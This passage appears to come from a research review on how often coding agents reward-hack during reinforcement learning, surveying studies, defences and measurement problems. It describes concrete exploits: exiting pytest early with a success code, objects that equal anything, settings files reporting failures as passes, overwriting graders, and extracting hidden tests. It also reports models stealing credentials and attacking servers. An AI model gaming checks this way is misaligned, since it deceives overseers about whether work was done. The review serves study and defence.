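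Rajan ran into the same difficulty with repairs. The reference solution failed 65 of 105 new tests written by a model. In one run, a model acting as judge declared 7 of 8 hackable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. With the later version of this method, however, all 35 tasks hacked on the newer benchmarks now have a test or grader that accepts the reference solution and rejects the exploit. To know whether a repair works, a developer has to run it on both the reference solution and the exploit.

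### Exploits that appear only after training starts

A reasonable objection to this screening is that it tests the environment against today's attackers, but the model changes during training and may find exploits they missed.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 256 coding repositories in eight groups, each with its own kind of weakness. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 160 steps. With no defence, hacks made up 36.9% of attempts over the whole run and about two thirds by the end. Repairing tasks one by one before training made little difference, with a hacking rate of 37.2%. The repair agent fixed just 9 of the 256 tasks because it could fix only exploits that the starting model already found.

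| Defence | Tasks repaired | Hacking during training | New tasks solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Before training, one task at a time | 9 | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Before training, copied to similar tasks | 192 | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| During training, copied to similar tasks | 256 | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The third row complicates the objection. The same early repairs were very effective once Lu and colleagues copied each one to other tasks with the same weakness. Two groups, 64 tasks in all, remained exploitable, but hacking didn't take over. Lu and colleagues think too few exploitable tasks remained for hacking to spread within 160 steps. It might have spread in a longer run.

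Repairs during training closed the last two groups as the model began to exploit them. Even when each repair took effect 50 steps late, hacking averaged only 0.38%, because most of the repairs were in place before hacking would have risen sharply at around step 72.

Repairing the environments after a model had learned to hack was much less effective. Lu and colleagues started one run from a model that already hacked in 88.3% of its training attempts. Repairs stopped the hacking on the training tasks within two steps, but the model still hacked 85.7% of the time on new, unrepaired tasks.

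This experiment probably overstates how fast hacking appears, because the starting model had already learned from 3,000 examples of it. It may also overstate how well copied repairs work, since each group contained 32 tasks with the same layout. Real collections are more varied, although tasks from a single automated pipeline often share much of their setup.

Detectors built before training have a similar weakness. In one environment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) caught 68% of the hacks in the data used to build it, but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking spread during training. A language model acting as judge did better, and it suppressed the hacking completely after the researchers improved its design.

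The objection therefore holds for one-time screening that treats each task separately. Developers can largely answer it if they repair whole classes of weakness and keep auditing attempts while the model trains, as Xiaomi's team did. They also have to act early, because a clean environment doesn't reliably remove a habit the model has already learned.

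## Whether reported reward hacking comes from unusual environments

The highest published rates of reward hacking mostly come from environments that researchers had made easy to exploit, or from tasks that no honest attempt could pass. This supports the claim's fourth premise, that frequent hacking requires an exceptionally weak verifier or a deliberate effort to provoke it. But one research group found frequent hacking on tasks it had built to resist cheating. Nearly all of that hacking came from a handful of tasks, so how unusual it is depends on whether you count environments, attempts or hard tasks.

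### Known loopholes and planted knowledge

In some experiments, researchers leave a loophole open on purpose and make sure the model knows about it. MacDiarmid and colleagues used this design in 2025 and showed that a model with such knowledge can learn to hack during reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used the same design with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

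The researchers' verifier ran each program with pytest, a common Python testing tool, and left three known loopholes open. A program could stop pytest early with a code that signals success, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or add a settings file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed. They either described these tricks in the prompt or trained the models beforehand on synthetic documents about them. They ran 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 hard programming contest problems.

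When the prompt described the tricks, all four models passed the verifier more and more often. They still solved almost none of the problems under a stricter check that didn't use pytest, so nearly every solution the verifier accepted was wrong. Prompts that forbade hacking delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. With the synthetic documents, hacking emerged in all four models even though the prompt never mentioned it.

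This experiment is weak evidence of how often hacking occurs in typical training data. The loopholes worked on every problem, the models knew about them in advance, and honest solutions were too rare to compete. The documents that planted this knowledge also seem to have mattered. Hu and colleagues gave the trained models' programs to other models as examples. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 51.5% to 84.9% of its submissions when the examples came from a Qwen model that mostly added the settings file, and in 15.2% to 18.6% when they came from a Gemma model that mostly stopped pytest early. When the source model had the same reinforcement learning without the documents, other models copied almost no hacks from it, probably because it had learned few.

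Still, planted knowledge is less artificial for a large model than for a small one. Pytest's exit codes and settings files are publicly documented, so a frontier model's training data probably already covers them.

### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the task description. The one-off version changes a single expected answer. For the page-count bug, the test might require 4 pages for 21 results. The conflicting version adds a contradictory test beside the original, so the function would have to return both 3 and 4. The agent's instructions are to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so it can pass only by breaking those instructions.

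GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems.

These rates depend heavily on the setup. The agents could read and edit the tests, submit repeatedly, and see which tests had failed. Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero but also lowered success on the original tasks. When agents could flag a faulty task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time under the strict one.

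A developer can remove impossible tasks before training by checking that each reference solution passes its tests. Zhong and colleagues did the reverse with SWE-bench, keeping only the altered tasks that the original fix failed. But the audits of SWE-Gym and SWE-bench Verified showed that a milder fault is common, in which tests reject some correct solutions. The reference solution passes these tests, so the check doesn't remove them, but an honest agent may have little chance of guessing the details they require.

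Even a few impossible tasks can add exploits to the training data, because every accepted attempt at them is an exploit. Suppose 5% of a developer's tasks are impossible and the model passes 54% of its attempts at them by cheating, while half of its attempts at the other tasks pass honestly. Exploits make up 5.4% of accepted attempts. If the model cheats only 9% of the time on impossible tasks, as GPT-5 did when it could flag a task, exploits make up 0.9%.

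Agents also cheated in some runs on the original, solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues had a model flag suspicious passing runs on those tasks, then read some of the flagged runs. Most of these were real attempts to cheat, such as edited tests and special cases. Because they read only flagged runs, this doesn't show how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists.

### Ordinary evaluation tasks

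The strongest evidence against the fourth premise comes from METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cheating on tasks in software development and AI research. METR hadn't designed these tasks to provoke hacking, and had tested them beforehand on people and AI agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult.

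The detailed figures are for an early version of OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and HCAST, a larger set of software tasks.

| Tasks | Runs | Runs with hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: speed up a model-training script | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| RE-Bench: build a scaffold for contest problems | 28 | 12 | 42.9% |
| RE-Bench: speed up a graphics-chip program | 24 | 6 | 25.0% |
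| RE-Bench: other tasks | 55 | None found | – |
| HCAST: two groups of tasks | 24 | 8 | 33.3% |
| HCAST: other tasks | 1,063 | None found | – |

The overall rates of reward hacking were 30.4% on RE-Bench and 0.7% on HCAST, but all the hacks counted on RE-Bench came from three tasks, and all those on HCAST came from two groups of tasks. The RE-Bench total excludes one task where METR couldn't tell whether models were hacking or had forgotten the instructions.

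Many of these hacks were clearly deliberate. On the training-script task, o3 computed the answer in advance and stored it so that the script would appear to run very fast. On another task, it replaced the function that graded its work with one that always returned a perfect score. After o3 planned one such hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

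Asking o3 not to hack made little difference. With the original prompt for the training-script task, o3 planned a hack at the outset in 80% of runs. It did so in 95% of runs when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 70% when asked not to reward hack. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so these differences could easily be chance.

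Whether this contradicts the premise depends on why RE-Bench produced so much hacking. METR's leading explanation is that o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have drawn attention to that option. By the standards in the previous section, a task with a visible scorer that the agent can overwrite is poorly designed, even if its designers tried to prevent cheating. METR also suggests that harder tasks or the scaffold may have contributed. If difficulty was the cause, better isolation would remove these particular hacks, but the difficulty could still lead the model to look for others.

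Hacking on ordinary tasks continued after o3. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. So hiding the tests helps only if the agent can't get information about them.

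METR gives no percentage for this model, but it shows how much the cheating affects the model's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
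| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Estimates this long depend on a small number of very long tasks, so the gap can be this large even if most attempts didn't involve cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates reliable. The interval in the middle row is wide because leaving out the cheating attempts left several of the long tasks with no data, which means every attempt at those tasks had involved cheating. If a developer had selected training data with a scorer that these attempts could fool, everything it accepted on those tasks would have been an exploit.

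Agents also hack outside METR's scaffold. *EvilGenie* (2025) observed explicit hacking on programming tasks by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* uses GSO, a benchmark where agents try to make code run faster, to argue that realistic but difficult tasks are enough to produce hacking. Two of METR's three worst RE-Bench tasks also reward speed. Agents may be more likely to hack a speed score than a simple pass or fail, because faking the timing can produce a result that no honest attempt could reach.

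### Developers' own figures

Developers can see both the environments and the accepted attempts, so their figures could settle much of this question. But some of the reward hacking rates they publish come from special tests rather than training. For example, *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates on impossible tasks that were separate from the training environments.

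| Test | Instruction against hacking | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | No | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Impossible coding problems | Yes | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | No | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Yes | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The newer model hacks less and responds better to instructions. But these rates, like those from ImpossibleBench, come from tasks the model can't complete honestly, so they can't show how much hacking its training data contained.

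Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded. Anthropic found only modest effects on behaviour but considers the trend worth watching. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment described earlier, training on honest solutions that came with similar reasoning seemed to increase hacking, which is a reason for concern.

In another Anthropic study, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 production training environments that they knew were hackable. The model learned to hack, and in simulated tests it also stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. The starting checkpoint never made such attacks.

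The study shows that a number of exploitable environments exist outside toy experiments. It doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers selected those 80 environments, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many they chose from. Qi and colleagues describe the result as a plausible picture of a real training run without the company's work to prevent and detect hacking. Most developers presumably do some of that work, so a typical run falls somewhere between this one and one with no hacking.

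Xiaomi provides the clearest figure from inside a large training run, with hacks confirmed in under 2% of attempts when defences against hacking were in place. Du and colleagues' LEGO-RL rates for coding tasks without such defences are too ambiguous for comparison.

### What a model does and what its filter accepted

Most of these rates describe how models behave in tests. The fourth premise is about what verifiers accept during training.

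| How the hacking arose | What the researchers counted | Result | Did a training verifier accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted loopholes | Accepted programs that fail a strict check | Nearly all, when the prompt described the loopholes | Yes |
| Impossible coding tasks | GPT-5's passes | 2.9% to 76% | No, these were tests |
| Ordinary evaluation tasks | o3's attempts to hack | 0.7% and 30.4% | No, these were tests |
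| Xiaomi's training run | Confirmed hacks among training attempts | Below 2% | The reward for confirmed hacks was zero |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) notes that they did so even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. The attack happened during a cyber evaluation, so it isn't evidence about what a success filter accepted for training.

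A model's behaviour in tests can still be indirect evidence about its training. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its evaluation scores, and concludes that it had learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward. Khursheed and colleagues provide some support for that inference. When they trained GPT-OSS 20B in coding environments known to be hackable, its hacking rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Training the model beforehand to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, didn't prevent this.

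But a model's hacking rate is a poor guide to how many exploits its training data contained. On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, the same model's hacking rate rose only slightly, so hacking that shows up on one test can be absent on another. In the contamination experiments described earlier, fine-tuning data with about 1% exploits was enough to make some models usually hack after reinforcement learning. A model that hacks in 30% of its runs may therefore have learned from data that was almost entirely honest. This would be consistent with the first premise, that most accepted attempts are honest, but it would also mean that the few dishonest ones can do a great deal of harm.

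A model's rate of attempted hacks can also overstate how many exploits an outcome filter would keep. METR counted attempts that failed, as many did, and runs in which o3 searched for leaked answers that didn't exist. The filter would discard these attempts unless the agent went on to solve the task some other way.

### What counts as a typical environment

Researchers could disagree about whether hacking was unusual even if they had complete access to the training data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments and the model makes eight attempts at each. In the 800 easier environments, it succeeds honestly in 60% of attempts. In the 200 harder ones, it succeeds honestly in 5%. Fifty of the harder environments have a loophole, which the model exploits in 20% of its attempts there.

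| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Environments with a loophole | 5% |
| All attempts that use an exploit | 1% |
| Accepted attempts that use an exploit | 2% |
| Accepted attempts at hard tasks that use an exploit | 50% |

All four figures describe the same data. A defender of the premise can say that 95% of the environments have no loophole and 98% of the accepted attempts are honest, while a critic can say that half of what the model learns from hard tasks is cheating.

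METR's results for o3 are a real example of the same problem. If you pool the two sets of tasks, o3 hacked in 47 of 1,215 runs, or 3.9%. If you give each set equal weight, the rate is 15.6%. The pooled figure is lower only because METR made more than eight times as many runs on HCAST as on the other set.

The best measure depends on how the developer uses the data. If the developer fine-tunes on every accepted attempt, the relevant figure in the example is 2%. The effective share is higher if the developer keeps one attempt per task or uses GRPO, because both give hard tasks more influence. If training is meant to teach the model things it can't yet do reliably, the share on hard tasks matters most, since the model has less to learn from tasks it usually solves.

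Evidence is mixed on whether harder tasks increase hacking. According to a summary of *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests agents that use tools, exploit rates rise as tasks involve longer chains of steps, and even models that almost never hack start to do so on harder versions. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on their impossible tasks, where models cheated more when the original task was easy.

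These results may be compatible. On an impossible task, an honest attempt always fails, so difficulty affects only how much of the software the agent must understand before it can cheat. On a solvable task, greater difficulty also makes honest success rarer, so exploits make up a larger share of the passes. Training tasks are mostly solvable, so the second case is the better guide to training. Hu and colleagues saw something similar when models passed programs along a chain. Overall, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks, but on hard tasks hacking persisted in several chains after the original hacker had left.

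The fourth premise is therefore best supported as a claim about how many environments produce hacking. METR detected no hacking in most of its tasks, and most of the extreme rates elsewhere came from artificial conditions. The premise is much weaker for hard tasks, and it is wrong if it means frequent hacking occurs only where someone has tried to provoke it.

### Reporting bias

Published cases probably make hacking look more common than it is. A model that rewrites its own grader makes a more interesting paper than one that fixes a bug. METR says it focused on o3 because it had many examples from that model. Few groups publish results like EleutherAI's, in which models were slow to learn hacking. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, write that earlier work on detection had trouble getting hacks from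 natural attempts. They generated their own examples with a model, which they would have had less reason to do if natural hacks were plentiful.

Other biases make hacking look rarer. Large developers keep most of their training data private, and they have little incentive to publish high hacking rates for their own products. Outside evaluators sometimes need a developer's approval to publish. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because it used confidential information, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

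Researchers also miss hacks. When METR used two methods to look for hacks in another model's runs, the methods found five in total, but both methods found only two of them. In ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by cheating, model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If Xiaomi's grader missed half of the hacks in its training run, the true rate could have been nearly 4%.

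That grader may have done better, because it compared several attempts at the same task. On Deshpande and colleagues' examples, the best model's score rose from 45% to 63% when it could compare attempts instead of judging each alone. The score reflects both missed hacks and false alarms, so it can't be used directly to correct a published rate.

Low rates can also come from unusual environments. Xiaomi's figure shows what a careful developer can achieve, and is probably too low for developers who do less to secure their environments. Rajan's audits of public training data are less likely to be biased in either direction, because they covered accepted patches whether or not anyone suspected a hack. However, most of that data came from stronger models' attempts. A similar audit of a developer's own accepted attempts, with separate figures for hard tasks, would test the fourth premise far better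 than another count of how often models cheat in evaluations.
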